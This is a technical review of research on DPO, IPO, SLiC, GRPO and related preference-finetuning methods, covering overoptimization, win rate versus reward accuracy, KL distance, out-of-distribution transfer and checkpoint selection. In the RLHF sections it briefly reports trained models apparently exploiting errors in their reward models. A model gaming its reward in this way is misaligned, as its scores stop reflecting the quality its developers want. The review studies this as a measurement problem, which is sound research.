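A single run cannot show whether the turn depends on the model's size or on the DPO loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* covers 63 configurations, combining three sizes of Pythia (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), seven values of $\beta$ and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). All three losses depend on the margin, which is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss always falls a little as the margin widens. The IPO loss rises as the margin moves away from 1 in either direction, and the SLiC loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1.

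Each model trained for one epoch on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from the dataset of Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 then compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset. The responses and the judge again differ from those in training, but the posts come from the same source.

For all three losses, win rate rose with KL distance to a peak and then fell. This pattern appeared both among the final models alone and when the plots included four intermediate checkpoints per run. A formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends in another set of runs with the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 on HH-RLHF.

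In runs with a weak penalty on KL distance, win rate peaked about a quarter of the way through the epoch, then declined while KL distance kept growing. At 128 pairs per update, this was after about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Much of the useful training was therefore finished soon after the learning rate reached its full value.

Model size and the choice of loss both affected the outcome. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further in KL distance than the larger ones, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. IPO models generally stayed closer to the starting model, and the largest one's win rate fell little or not at all. A decline in win rate is therefore common with these methods, but it doesn't always happen within one epoch.

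DPO models learn to write longer answers, but this does not seem to fully explain the decline, because adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs did not remove it and may have made it worse. Smaller models did rely more on length, in that a linear fit to answer length explained more of the variation in their implicit rewards than in those of the larger models.

The same experiments tested whether a developer could have found the peak without generating any summaries. For DPO and SLiC, reward accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but it arose entirely because larger models were better at both ranking and writing summaries. Among models of the same size, there was no correlation. Training loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did.

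A correlation near zero is compatible with the reversal that Chen and colleagues saw. Suppose five checkpoints have reward accuracies of 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68%, and win rates of 40, 50, 55, 50 and 40%. The correlation is 0.98 over the first three checkpoints, −0.98 over the last three and exactly zero over all five. Pooling the checkpoints hides the strong relation on each side of the peak in win rate. But two unrelated scores would also give a correlation near zero, so the pooled result cannot show that a reversal happened.

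### Held-out accuracy across settings

Chen and colleagues' main plots use training data, so they do not show whether accuracy on held-out pairs would have given a warning. He, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Ultra-DPO* (November 2026). They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF and then applied DPO. They measured reward accuracy on 1,000 held-out pairs and used GPT-5.2 to compare 1,000 of the model's answers to held-out prompts with the starting model's answers.

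Held-out reward accuracy kept rising with KL distance, while win rate peaked and then declined. Although the model had not trained on the held-out pairs, other models wrote their answers, so accuracy on these pairs can be a poor indicator of how good the finetuned model's own answers are.

Each point in these plots is a model trained with a different penalty strength, according to a later description by He and colleagues. Their search covered six values of $\beta$ for DPO, from 0.001 to 0.5. The decline is therefore a difference between models trained with weak penalties and models trained with stronger ones, and it need not occur during any single run. When they followed one DPO run through training, its win rate peaked at 84.7% and ended at 84.4%. The margin of error with 1,000 prompts is about two points, so this difference is too small to count as a decline. Another DPO run, from a different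 comparison, finished at its peak of 83.1%.

A developer who uses held-out reward accuracy to choose $\beta$ could pick a value that is much too small, but one who has already found a good $\beta$ may see no harm from training to the end of the epoch. The Reddit experiments did show declines within runs, though mostly where the penalty was weak.

Held-out accuracy can also fail to reflect the benefit of more training data. He et al. trained models on 10, 30, 50 and 100% of HH-RLHF, tuning each method separately for each amount. Reward accuracy levelled off at about half the data, while win rate kept improving well beyond that.

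*ECHO* reports the strongest correlations of this kind, also from comparing separate runs, in this case 17 runs with Llama 2 on UltraFeedback. Two public reward models compared each finetuned model's answers to 300 held-out prompts with those of the model before training. Runs with higher held-out accuracy had lower win rates, with Spearman correlations of −0.78 and −0.79 for the two reward models. The starting model had no instruction training, so the win rates are useful only for comparing the runs.

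Held-out accuracy in these runs levelled off between 93 and 97% within 300 to 500 steps, a narrow range for ranking them. The margin between the preferred and rejected answers kept growing after that, and the unmodified run with the largest margin typically collapsed. Some very different recipes also had similar win rates. Ordinary DPO won 66 to 68% of prompts, and a baseline without the DPO loss, trained only to raise the probability of given answers, won 64%, a difference within the margin of error for 300 prompts. The correlations are strong, but a few runs that went badly wrong may account for much of their strength.

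### How near is near

These studies do not agree on a distance at which the scores stop moving together, partly because they measured distance differently.

| Study | Points compared | Where win rate began to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Checkpoints of one run | Within the first epoch, with distance measured in weights |
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | 63 configurations, with intermediate checkpoints | After about a quarter of an epoch where the penalty was weak |
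| He and colleagues | DPO models from a search over six values of $\beta$ | Beyond a peak in KL distance, with little or no decline in a tuned run |
| *ECHO* | 17 separate runs | No turning point, as the comparison is between runs |

He and colleagues give the KL distance for one DPO model that performed about as well as any of their others. It won 84.9% of comparisons at a distance of 16.85. At that distance, a typical answer from the model is about 20 million times as probable as it was under the starting model. For a 200-token answer, that is an average increase of about 9% in the probability of each token.

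Different training methods can produce very different results at the same KL distance. Ultra-DPO, the method that He and colleagues propose, adds a term to the DPO loss that trains the model on its own new answers, using DPO's implicit reward to score them. It reached a win rate of 87.8% at a KL distance of 46.79, almost three times the DPO model's distance. A related method called DICE, which first completes DPO and then trains again on the model's own ranked answers, reached 82.9% at a distance of 61.63. The point at which a model gets worse therefore also depends on which answers it learned from, so a safe KL distance found for one method should not be used for another.

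### Probability moves away from the stored answers

DPO can widen the margin between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracks the combined probability of the two answers and reports that it gradually declines during DPO training. Since all probabilities sum to one, answers outside the data must become more likely. The fixed dataset therefore represents a shrinking part of what the model writes.

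In the Reddit experiments, win rate first rose and then fell as the preferred summaries became less probable on held-out data. A developer therefore cannot tell from a decline in these probabilities alone whether finetuning is improving the model or damaging it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* uses a small example to show why the loss does not determine which answers gain probability. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the second to the first. If the starting model gave these two answers equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. This is true of a model that writes each of them half the time, but also of a model that almost always writes the third answer, which nobody has judged, and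 the other two equally rarely. Real datasets rarely contain such contradictions, but they cover a tiny share of possible answers, and many different models can fit them equally well.

The same paper tested this in a small artificial task where the probability of every sequence could be calculated. A network learned from three demonstrations and one comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, though DPO's results varied between runs. Using only one comparison exaggerates the problem, so the task illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength in a real model.

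He and colleagues took a more direct measurement by applying the implicit reward to answers that the current model had written. At five points in an epoch, they sampled two answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts and checked whether the implicit reward was higher for the answer that GPT-5.2 chose. This measures reward accuracy under a response shift, which is close to what this report needs, but the judge also differs from the crowdworkers who labelled the training pairs.

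| Share of the epoch completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 54.4% | 54.6% |

Agreement fell by almost six points, mostly early in the epoch, and ended only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Each figure has a margin of error of about three points. The implicit reward may have become less reliable as the model moved away from the stored answers. But the pairs also changed between checkpoints. If training made the model's two answers to a prompt more alike, they would be harder to rank correctly even if the reward had not deteriorated. Scoring one fixed set of the model's early answers at every checkpoint would separate these explanations.

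### Does RLHF only postpone the break?

He and colleagues observed the decline under DPO but not under RLHF. For RLHF they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The learned reward and the win rate rose together over the whole range they tested. This could mean that the decline is specific to learning from stored answers.

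He and colleagues used a different training score for each method, which makes the two results harder to compare directly. They compared win rate with accuracy on stored pairs for DPO, and with the reward of the model's own answers for GRPO. GPT-5.2 also judged the model's own writing, so a closer relation between the two scores is to be expected for GRPO.

They also measured accuracy on stored pairs for the models trained by reinforcement learning, and it was much lower. As KL distance grew, it eventually fell below 50%, meaning that the models' implicit rewards disagreed with the human labels more often than they agreed. He and colleagues attribute this to the models exploiting errors in the reward model. That may be part of the reason, but GRPO also has no direct incentive to make stored answers more or less probable. A model that has learned to produce better answers might well assign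 less probability to both answers in a pair, and which one loses probability faster is weak evidence of the model's quality.

GRPO had also not reached the win rate at which DPO began to decline. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs on HH-RLHF. Online DPO uses the DPO loss, but on pairs of new answers that the current model writes and the reward model ranks. Skywork is a public reward model that none of these methods used in training.

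| Method | Source of the answers | Win rate by GPT-5.2 | Skywork reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | 84.3% ± 0.5 | 6.6 ± 0.3 |
| Online DPO | The model itself | 81.7% ± 1.8 | 7.5 ± 1.7 |
| GRPO | The model itself | 81.6% ± 1.9 | 8.2 ± 0.6 |
| Ultra-DPO | Both | 87.8% ± 0.8 | 10.4 ± 0.3 |

DPO ranks above GRPO when GPT-5.2 is the judge, but below it when Skywork is. The choice of judge can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods, and it might also change the point at which a model appears to get worse. DPO also had the higher win rate at comparable KL distances when those distances were small.

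Online DPO uses the same loss as ordinary DPO but trains on new answers from the current model, labeled by a reward model. Its reward and its accuracy on stored pairs at a given KL distance were almost the same as those of RLHF. The difference between ordinary DPO and RLHF therefore seems to come mainly from the source of the answers and labels. New answers keep the training data close to what the model currently writes, but the quality of their labels depends on the reward model.

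Those labels do become less reliable in longer RLHF runs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes runs that used one reward model for training and a second only for evaluation. For every size of model trained, the two rewards agreed closely early on and later diverged. The evaluation model then gave the lower score, probably because the trained models had begun to exploit errors in the training reward model.

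This is a weaker divergence than the one in DPO. The evaluation score may be lower but still rising, in which case the two rewards remain positively correlated while the gap between them widens. The two reward models may also share some mistakes, so the true gap could be larger than the measured one, and the paper describes the result as inconclusive. Human comparisons of checkpoints would be more rigorous, but they are slow and expensive. Gao and colleagues, who used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, found that quality eventually fell under reinforcement learning. The absence of a decline in the GRPO runs is therefore best read as applying only to the range tested.

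Training a model on its own new answers can fail faster than DPO when the reward is poor. He and colleagues varied only the weight of the Ultra-DPO term that rewards the model's own answers. At a weight of 0.03, win rate reached 87.8% and stayed there. At 0.05 it rose to 86.9% and then fell to 54.9% by the end of the run, and at 0.10 it finished at 2.2%. Outdated data cannot fully explain these two declines, because the model was learning from answers it had just written. The reward came from the model's own implicit preferences, which agreed with GPT-5.2 only 54 to 60% of the time in the test above, and giving this weak signal more influence was enough to make win rate collapse.

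## Comparisons of finished models inside and outside the training domain

Some studies score only finished models but, unlike the studies of training runs, use the same metric on familiar and unfamiliar prompts. They can therefore show how much a model's win rate drops on unfamiliar prompts, and whether the best method in the training domain is also the best elsewhere. They can't show when during training the relation between the two scores changed.

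### Six methods on Reddit and news

Karouzos and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with supervised finetuning and five preference methods: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO combines supervised finetuning on the preferred answer with a term that lowers the odds of the rejected one, and it doesn't use a reference model.

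For summarisation, the source domain, which supplies the human preferences, was Reddit posts, and the target domain was CNN and Daily Mail articles. For question answering, the source was the Reddit forum AskEngineers and the target was AskCulinary. GPT-5-nano compared each model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset. Karouzos and colleagues also tested safety, with cybercrime as the source and violence and physical harm as the target. A moderation tool scored those answers, so the results are not comparable with win rates.

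The table shows Llama's win rates on summarisation for models trained only on Reddit. It includes two DPO models because one was trained without the supervised stage.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised finetuning | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| DPO, first model | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| DPO, second model | 85.2% | 38.3% | 46.9 |
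| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO, KTO and ORPO do best in the training domain but transfer poorly. They point to the first DPO model's gap between Reddit and news win rates, which is about eight times GRPO's. This gap is weak evidence of poor transfer, because the two models have almost the same win rate on news and the DPO model's is 27 points higher on Reddit. Most of the gap also existed before finetuning, which raised the DPO model's win rate by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news and so widened the gap by less than three points. The second DPO model is a better example of poor transfer, because it gained 40 points on Reddit but only 22 on news.

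Starting from the supervised model in the second row, PPO lowered the Reddit score by 15 points and raised the news score by 24, so the two scores moved in opposite directions between the start and the end of preference finetuning. The in-distribution score, Reddit, fell, which differs from the pattern that reports of overoptimisation describe. With OLMo, PPO raised both scores slightly.

### Does the ranking survive the shift?

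The published win rates can also show whether models that score higher on the source tend to score higher on the target. The Spearman correlations below are this reference's own calculations. The first column covers the nine finetuned models that trained only on source data. The second adds models whose supervised stage included target data, and the third adds models trained on artificial preferences for the target domain.

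| Task and model | Source data only (9) | With target data in the supervised stage (21) | All finetuned models (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Llama | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Summarisation, OLMo | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Question answering, Llama | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Question answering, OLMo | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Most of the correlations are positive, but their size varies widely with the task, the model and the choice of models. With only nine models, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily arise by chance, and only one entry in the first column exceeds that.

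For Llama on summarisation, the Reddit ranking does not predict the news ranking, because of the two reinforcement learning models. PPO has the lowest Reddit score of the nine models and the highest news score, and GRPO has the second-highest news score despite a middling Reddit score. Among the other seven models, the correlation is 0.71. Separating the two groups is a post hoc choice, so the pattern needs testing elsewhere. If it holds, in-distribution scores are more useful for comparing similar methods than for choosing between DPO and reinforcement learning.

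OLMo's correlation of 0.91 arises differently, mostly from a gap between models that improved a great deal and models that barely changed. It would help little in choosing among the good ones. Six of OLMo's nine source-only models finished within three points of one another on Reddit, at about the win rate from before finetuning, so their order is probably noise. When the supervised stage included news articles, DPO on Reddit preferences reached win rates of 88 to 91% on Reddit and 60 to 67% on news. It is unclear why news articles should help so much with Reddit posts.

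One number used for the third column is uncertain. The paper's table gives a Reddit win rate of 71.9% for the Llama model trained with PPO on artificial preferences, but its text gives 31.9%. Using the lower figure would reduce the correlation from 0.42 to 0.34.

Another problem with the question-answering scores is that the judge may not penalise what the shift makes worse. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a DPO model trained on AskEngineers wrote about burning fat, smoke and fire. Karouzos and colleagues note that the judge often rates such engineering-style answers as helpful, though they do not suit a cooking forum. Their volunteers agreed with the judge on 62 to 80% of the answers where they had a preference, about as often as they agreed with one another. Without the artificial preferences, most of the cooking scores lie within ten points of each other, so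 errors by the judge could change their order.

All these results come from one final checkpoint per model, with one choice of settings for each method. A different learning rate or $\beta$ might change a method's rank in both domains, or in only one.

### Adding the new domain to training

Karouzos and colleagues tried several ways of narrowing the gap without human preferences from the target domain. The simplest was to include target data in the supervised stage and then run preference finetuning on the source as usual. When the supervised stage mixed Reddit and news data, Llama's DPO model had win rates of 87.7% on Reddit and 68.5% on news. The two DPO models trained without news data scored within three points of this on Reddit, but their win rates on news were only 58.1% and 38.3%. Models with similar in-distribution scores therefore differed by as much as 30 points out-of-distribution.

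The order of the stages matters too. Supervised finetuning on news and then on Reddit gave scores of 67.2% on Reddit and 56.4% on news. The opposite order gave 61.0% and 35.2%, so the model that finished with news was the worse news summariser. Karouzos and colleagues also added a supervised Reddit stage between supervised training on news and DPO on Reddit, which raised the Reddit score from 67.8% to 91.9% and the news score from 56.8% to 65.6%. The two scores moved in the same direction in both comparisons, but the news score changed over three times as much as the Reddit score in the first and about a third as much in the second.

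The strategy with the highest news scores was pseudo-labelling, which works as follows:

1. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, writes three summaries of each news article.
2. Each of these summaries becomes a preferred answer, and the dataset's original summary becomes the rejected one.
3. The smaller model trains on these pairs in both the supervised and the preference stage.

For Llama, supervised finetuning alone on the larger model's summaries gave the best result of all, 83.4% on news. Adding DPO lowered this to 78.5%. A tenth of the artificial data worked about as well as the full set.

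These numbers are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The judge compares each model's summary with the dataset's original summary, which the model was trained to treat as rejected. When Karouzos and colleagues checked 200 of the synthetic news pairs, the judge preferred the larger model's summary 96.5% of the time, so a small model that imitates the larger one should win most comparisons.

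The pseudo-labelling models also reversed the two domains, since they trained on news in both stages and Reddit was unfamiliar. The supervised model still had a 95.7% win rate on Reddit, 12 points higher than on news, probably because the Reddit reference summaries are easier to beat.

The high win rates came with a loss of variety that was not visible in either the Reddit or the news win rates. A score for how much 16 summaries of the same article differ in meaning was 0.46 for supervised finetuning on Reddit, 0.24 for DPO on Reddit, and 0.07 for both methods on the artificial data. After pseudo-labelling, the DPO model used the same template to summarise articles about food trends, Greek islands and the rules of football.

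### Earlier comparisons with supervised finetuning

This line of work goes back to *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024), which compared supervised finetuning, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. GPT-4 judged the answers against reference answers, both in and out of distribution. People often cite the paper for finding that RLHF generalises better than supervised finetuning, but the size of the advantage depended on the test.

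In summarisation, best-of-16 beat RLHF and RLHF beat supervised finetuning, both on Reddit and on news, and all three scores fell by similar amounts from Reddit to news. In this case the fall came from writing the summaries rather than from judging them. Best-of-16 picks from the supervised model's own summaries, so its score would have fallen further than the supervised model's if the reward model had also become much worse at picking on news. The reward model's accuracy was 75.8% on Reddit pairs and 71.6% on news pairs, and Kirk and colleagues argue that even this small drop may reflect less agreement among the people who labelled the news pairs.

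The second task was instruction following, with models trained on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and answers. The out-of-distribution tests were AlpacaEval, which draws prompts from several other sources, and Sequential Instructions, whose prompts each contain several steps. RLHF scored highest and supervised finetuning lowest on every test. The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores was about the same for all methods on AlpacaEval, but it was clearly larger for supervised finetuning than for RLHF on Sequential Instructions.

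Kirk and colleagues also compared the models directly. RLHF and best-of-16 had win rates against the supervised model that were about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on in-distribution data, although the gaps measured against reference answers had not differed.

RLHF greatly reduced the variety of summaries that the model wrote for the same post. When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, both performance and variety fell over the range they tried.

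### Small differences in safety, large ones elsewhere

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended this design to DPO, KTO and ORPO and added safety data to the preference training. Llama-3.1-70B judged whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer. The safety score combines how often a model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how harmless its answers are in general. The training prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF. BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are other collections of harmful requests. These are the results at a low sampling temperature.

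| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (in-distribution) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 87.4% | 60.3% | 38.6% |
| Best-of-16 | 90.3% | 63.4% | 41.0% |
| ORPO | 94.0% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| PPO | 94.9% | 85.7% | 99.5% |
| KTO | 96.3% | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| DPO | 98.2% | 90.5% | 98.2% |

The rankings agree well. By this reference's calculation, the Spearman correlation with the in-distribution score is 0.94 for BeaverTails and 0.83 for DataAdvisor. Part of this agreement comes from the choice of methods. The supervised model had no safety training, and best-of-16 samples from that model, so both were likely to score lowest on every dataset.

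However, the in-distribution scores are a poor guide to how much the methods differ out of distribution. They span 11 points, while the DataAdvisor scores span 61. KTO is slightly safer than PPO in-distribution but 24 points behind it on DataAdvisor. Although the correlation across all six methods is high, anyone choosing between these two by in-distribution score would have picked KTO, which did worse on both out-of-distribution tests.

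Rankings by factual accuracy are much less stable. The six methods scored between 76.1% and 80.3% on ordinary in-distribution instructions, a range too narrow to rank them reliably with about 1,000 prompts. ORPO ranked first in-distribution but fell behind DPO, KTO and best-of-16 on Sequential Instructions. The paper's appendix also lists two different sets of scores for PPO. The correlation between the in-distribution and Sequential Instructions rankings is 0.43 with one set and −0.09 with the other. Human raters agreed with the judge on 98.4% of answers to harmful requests but only 77.6% of factual judgments, so noisier judging may also explain some of the difference in stability.

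Janiak and colleagues also measured how similar the test prompts were to the training prompts, using numerical representations of their meaning. By this measure, Sequential Instructions was slightly more similar to the training data than the in-distribution test was. Its prompts are unfamiliar because of their difficulty. A developer who screened for unfamiliar data by topic or wording would have missed the one test on which Kirk and colleagues found a clear advantage for RLHF.

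### Reward models with equal scores at home

Comparisons of reward models avoid some of these problems, because reward accuracy doesn't depend on reference answers or on a judge of the model's writing. Lin and colleagues used reward accuracy to compare DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models. They trained both kinds on each of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets.

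The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in 52% of the in-distribution experiments and in more than 90% of the out-of-distribution ones. Across five settings with a distribution shift, the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

In five of the nine combinations of model and training data, the implicit reward was at least as accurate as the explicit reward in-distribution but less accurate out-of-distribution.

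| Model and training data | In-distribution, implicit | In-distribution, explicit | Out-of-distribution, implicit | Out-of-distribution, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, HH-RLHF | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-7B, Chatbot Arena | 81.2% | 79.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-7B, HH-RLHF | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 81.1% | 78.8% | 62.6% | 64.6% |
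| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 81.7% | 81.6% | 66.4% | 69.2% |

The second row is weak evidence because its results varied by about three points between random seeds. But the implicit reward was behind out-of-distribution in all nine combinations, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

These results don't imply that higher in-distribution accuracy harms out-of-distribution accuracy. Over the nine combinations, the better the implicit reward did against the explicit reward in-distribution, the less it tended to trail out-of-distribution (a Spearman correlation of 0.45, again calculated for this reference). The larger models were also generally better than Gemma-2B on both kinds of data. In the terms used for image classifiers, the two kinds of reward seem to lie on different lines, with the implicit reward a few points lower. In-distribution accuracy may therefore be a fair guide for choosing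 among explicit reward models but misleading for choosing between an explicit and an implicit reward.

Some individual datasets were exceptions. When Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the implicit reward was about one point better on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. With HH-RLHF as the training data, it was five points worse on Nectar. Razin and colleagues later attributed the implicit reward's weakness to its relying more on superficial cues in the wording of answers, since the two kinds of reward can share the same data, loss and language model and differ only in how they compute the reward.

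Lin and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects the answers a model writes. They had Gemma-2B, already trained with ordinary DPO, answer new prompts, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst answers, and trained the model on those pairs. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% after two rounds with the explicit reward, and to 11.1% after two rounds with the implicit reward. The reward that did better on unfamiliar pairs thus also produced the larger gain, though this was a single comparison with a small model.

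Reward accuracy also depends on whether the prompts or the responses shift. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated English prompts and summaries to make them unfamiliar to a reward model trained mainly on English. Its accuracy was 72.3% in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated summaries and 64.4% with both translated. Even replacing the prompts with random words lowered accuracy less than they expected. A reward model that makes little use of the prompt would show the same pattern, so a small drop under prompt shift doesn't necessarily mean the model generalizes to unfamiliar prompts.

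## Choosing settings and checkpoints by in-distribution scores

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep one. They often choose it by an in-distribution score, because measuring the loss on a few held-out preference pairs takes very little compute. This only works if the version that scores best in-distribution also does well out-of-distribution, so the choice depends on the two scores being correlated.

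### What a wrong choice costs

A correlation describes a whole ranking, but a developer keeps only one model. Regret measures the cost of that single choice. If $s_i$ is the out-of-distribution score of configuration $i$, then

$$\text{regret}_i=\frac{\max_j s_j-s_i}{\max_j s_j-\min_j s_j}.$$

The best configuration in the grid has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. Suppose a team trains five configurations and gets these made-up results:

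| Configuration | Validation loss | Out-of-distribution score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 62 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.52 | 70 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 68 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.66 | 50 | 1.00 |

The team keeps A, which has the lowest loss, but A's regret of 0.40 is the same as the average for a random pick, even though the Spearman correlation between low loss and high score is 0.70. The correlation is high mainly because D and E come last on both measures, which doesn't help the team choose among the top three.

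Regret is relative to the grid, so if the five scores had been within one point of each other, a setting with a regret of 1 would have scored at most one point below the best.

### Validation loss across a grid of DPO settings

Mahadik and colleagues measured regret for DPO on five sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each size for one epoch on about 259,000 preference pairs, using 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and computed the validation loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. They then scored the finished models on four chat benchmarks, in which a language model judges the answers, and seven static benchmarks, which have fixed marking rules and cover subjects such as mathematics, science and common sense. To average benchmarks with different scales, they converted each score to standard deviations from the mean of the configurations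 being compared.

The table shows the results of keeping the configuration with the lowest validation loss. The correlations pool all five sizes, and a positive value means lower loss went with better scores.

| Benchmarks | Mean regret | Rank correlation with low loss |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chat | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| All eleven | 0.53 | 0.14 |

A random pick would have a mean regret of 0.5 if the configurations were spread evenly between best and worst, so choosing by the loss was little or no better than choosing at random. The choice also mattered a good deal, since the best and worst settings at 4 billion parameters were about 295 Elo points apart.

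At 0.6 billion parameters, the configuration with the lowest loss scored worst on the chat benchmarks. This result deserves little weight because the study's two judges disagreed at this size. Their rankings of the nine configurations common to all sizes had a correlation of −0.27, compared with 0.90 to 0.98 at the larger sizes.

Choosing by validation loss worked better in an earlier search by the same team. For each model size, an algorithm proposed 20 configurations in sequence to minimize validation loss. The configuration with the lowest loss had a mean regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat benchmarks. At 4 billion parameters, it ranked first of 19 on the static benchmarks and 16th on the chat ones. This search allowed values of $\beta$ up to 1, while the main grid stopped at 0.04 for most sizes, so the search probably included more settings that were bad by any measure.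 Validation loss may be useful for ruling out such settings but not for ranking the good ones. The search also started from differently trained models, so the wider range may not be the only reason for the difference.

### No single ranking to predict

The weak correlations would be stronger evidence against choosing configurations by in-distribution score if the benchmarks ranked the configurations alike. Mahadik and colleagues therefore correlated the benchmarks with one another. Each correlation below is an average over pairs of benchmarks or, for the loss, over the benchmarks in a group.

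| Qwen3 size | Chat with chat | Static with static | Low loss with chat | Low loss with static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.19 | −0.18 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 | 0.47 | −0.08 |

Static benchmarks were barely correlated with one another (0.08 on average over the five sizes) or with validation loss (0.05). Choosing settings by a science test would therefore work about as badly for a truthfulness test as choosing them by validation loss. Because the benchmarks rank the settings differently, no in-distribution score could match all of their rankings.

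Rankings on different chat benchmarks agree fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.66, but the loss correlates with them at only 0.26. The agreement between benchmarks could partly reflect preferences the judges share, such as for longer answers. The quirks of a single judge are unlikely to explain it, because the two judges agree closely.

Chat and static scores can also peak at opposite settings. At 8 billion parameters, with the same $\beta$, the lowest learning rate in the grid gave the best average chat score, and the highest, which was ten times larger, gave the best average static score. The best learning rates for chat and static benchmarks also differed in all three Llama models that Mahadik and colleagues tested. In the largest of these, the ranking of settings on AlpacaEval was roughly the reverse of their ranking on the other three chat benchmarks.

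### Is the metric or the data to blame?

The regret figures reflect a change of metric as well as unfamiliar data. Validation loss is computed on stored pairs of answers, while the benchmarks score the model's own answers or its choice among fixed options. The study doesn't include an in-distribution win rate, measured on held-out prompts from the training collection, which would have kept the metric closer to that of the chat benchmarks. Ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge within a single run even on training prompts, so some of the regret would probably remain without any shift in prompts.

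The loss also depends on $\beta$, so Mahadik and colleagues ranked the learning rates within each value of $\beta$ as well. They did the same with reward accuracy on the training pairs, which does not change when $\beta$ rescales a fixed model's rewards. The table gives the rank correlations with the average over all eleven benchmarks.

| Qwen3 size | Low loss, whole grid | Low loss, fixed $\beta$ | Training reward accuracy, fixed $\beta$ |
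|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.48 | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Fixing $\beta$ improved the correlation at 14 billion parameters but worsened it at 0.6 billion, so the dependence on $\beta$ cannot be the main problem. But each value of $\beta$ was tested with only a few learning rates, and each configuration was trained only once, so several of these correlations could change sign if the runs were repeated.

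Reward accuracy ranked the settings almost perfectly for the two smallest models and badly for the rest. The best learning rate on the eleven benchmarks was also much lower for the larger models, falling from $8\times10^{-6}$ at 1.7 billion parameters to $4\times10^{-7}$ at 14 billion. Small models may still have benefited from fitting the training pairs more closely, while larger ones were already past the point where a closer fit helped at most of the settings tested. Nobody measured KL distance in these runs, so this is a guess.

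*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for customer-service models that use software tools. On stored pairs, the most informative sign of a good checkpoint was that the correct response had become more probable than under the starting model, while margin and reward accuracy were less informative. This may not hold for other tasks, since in the Reddit experiments win rate at first rose while the preferred summaries became less probable.

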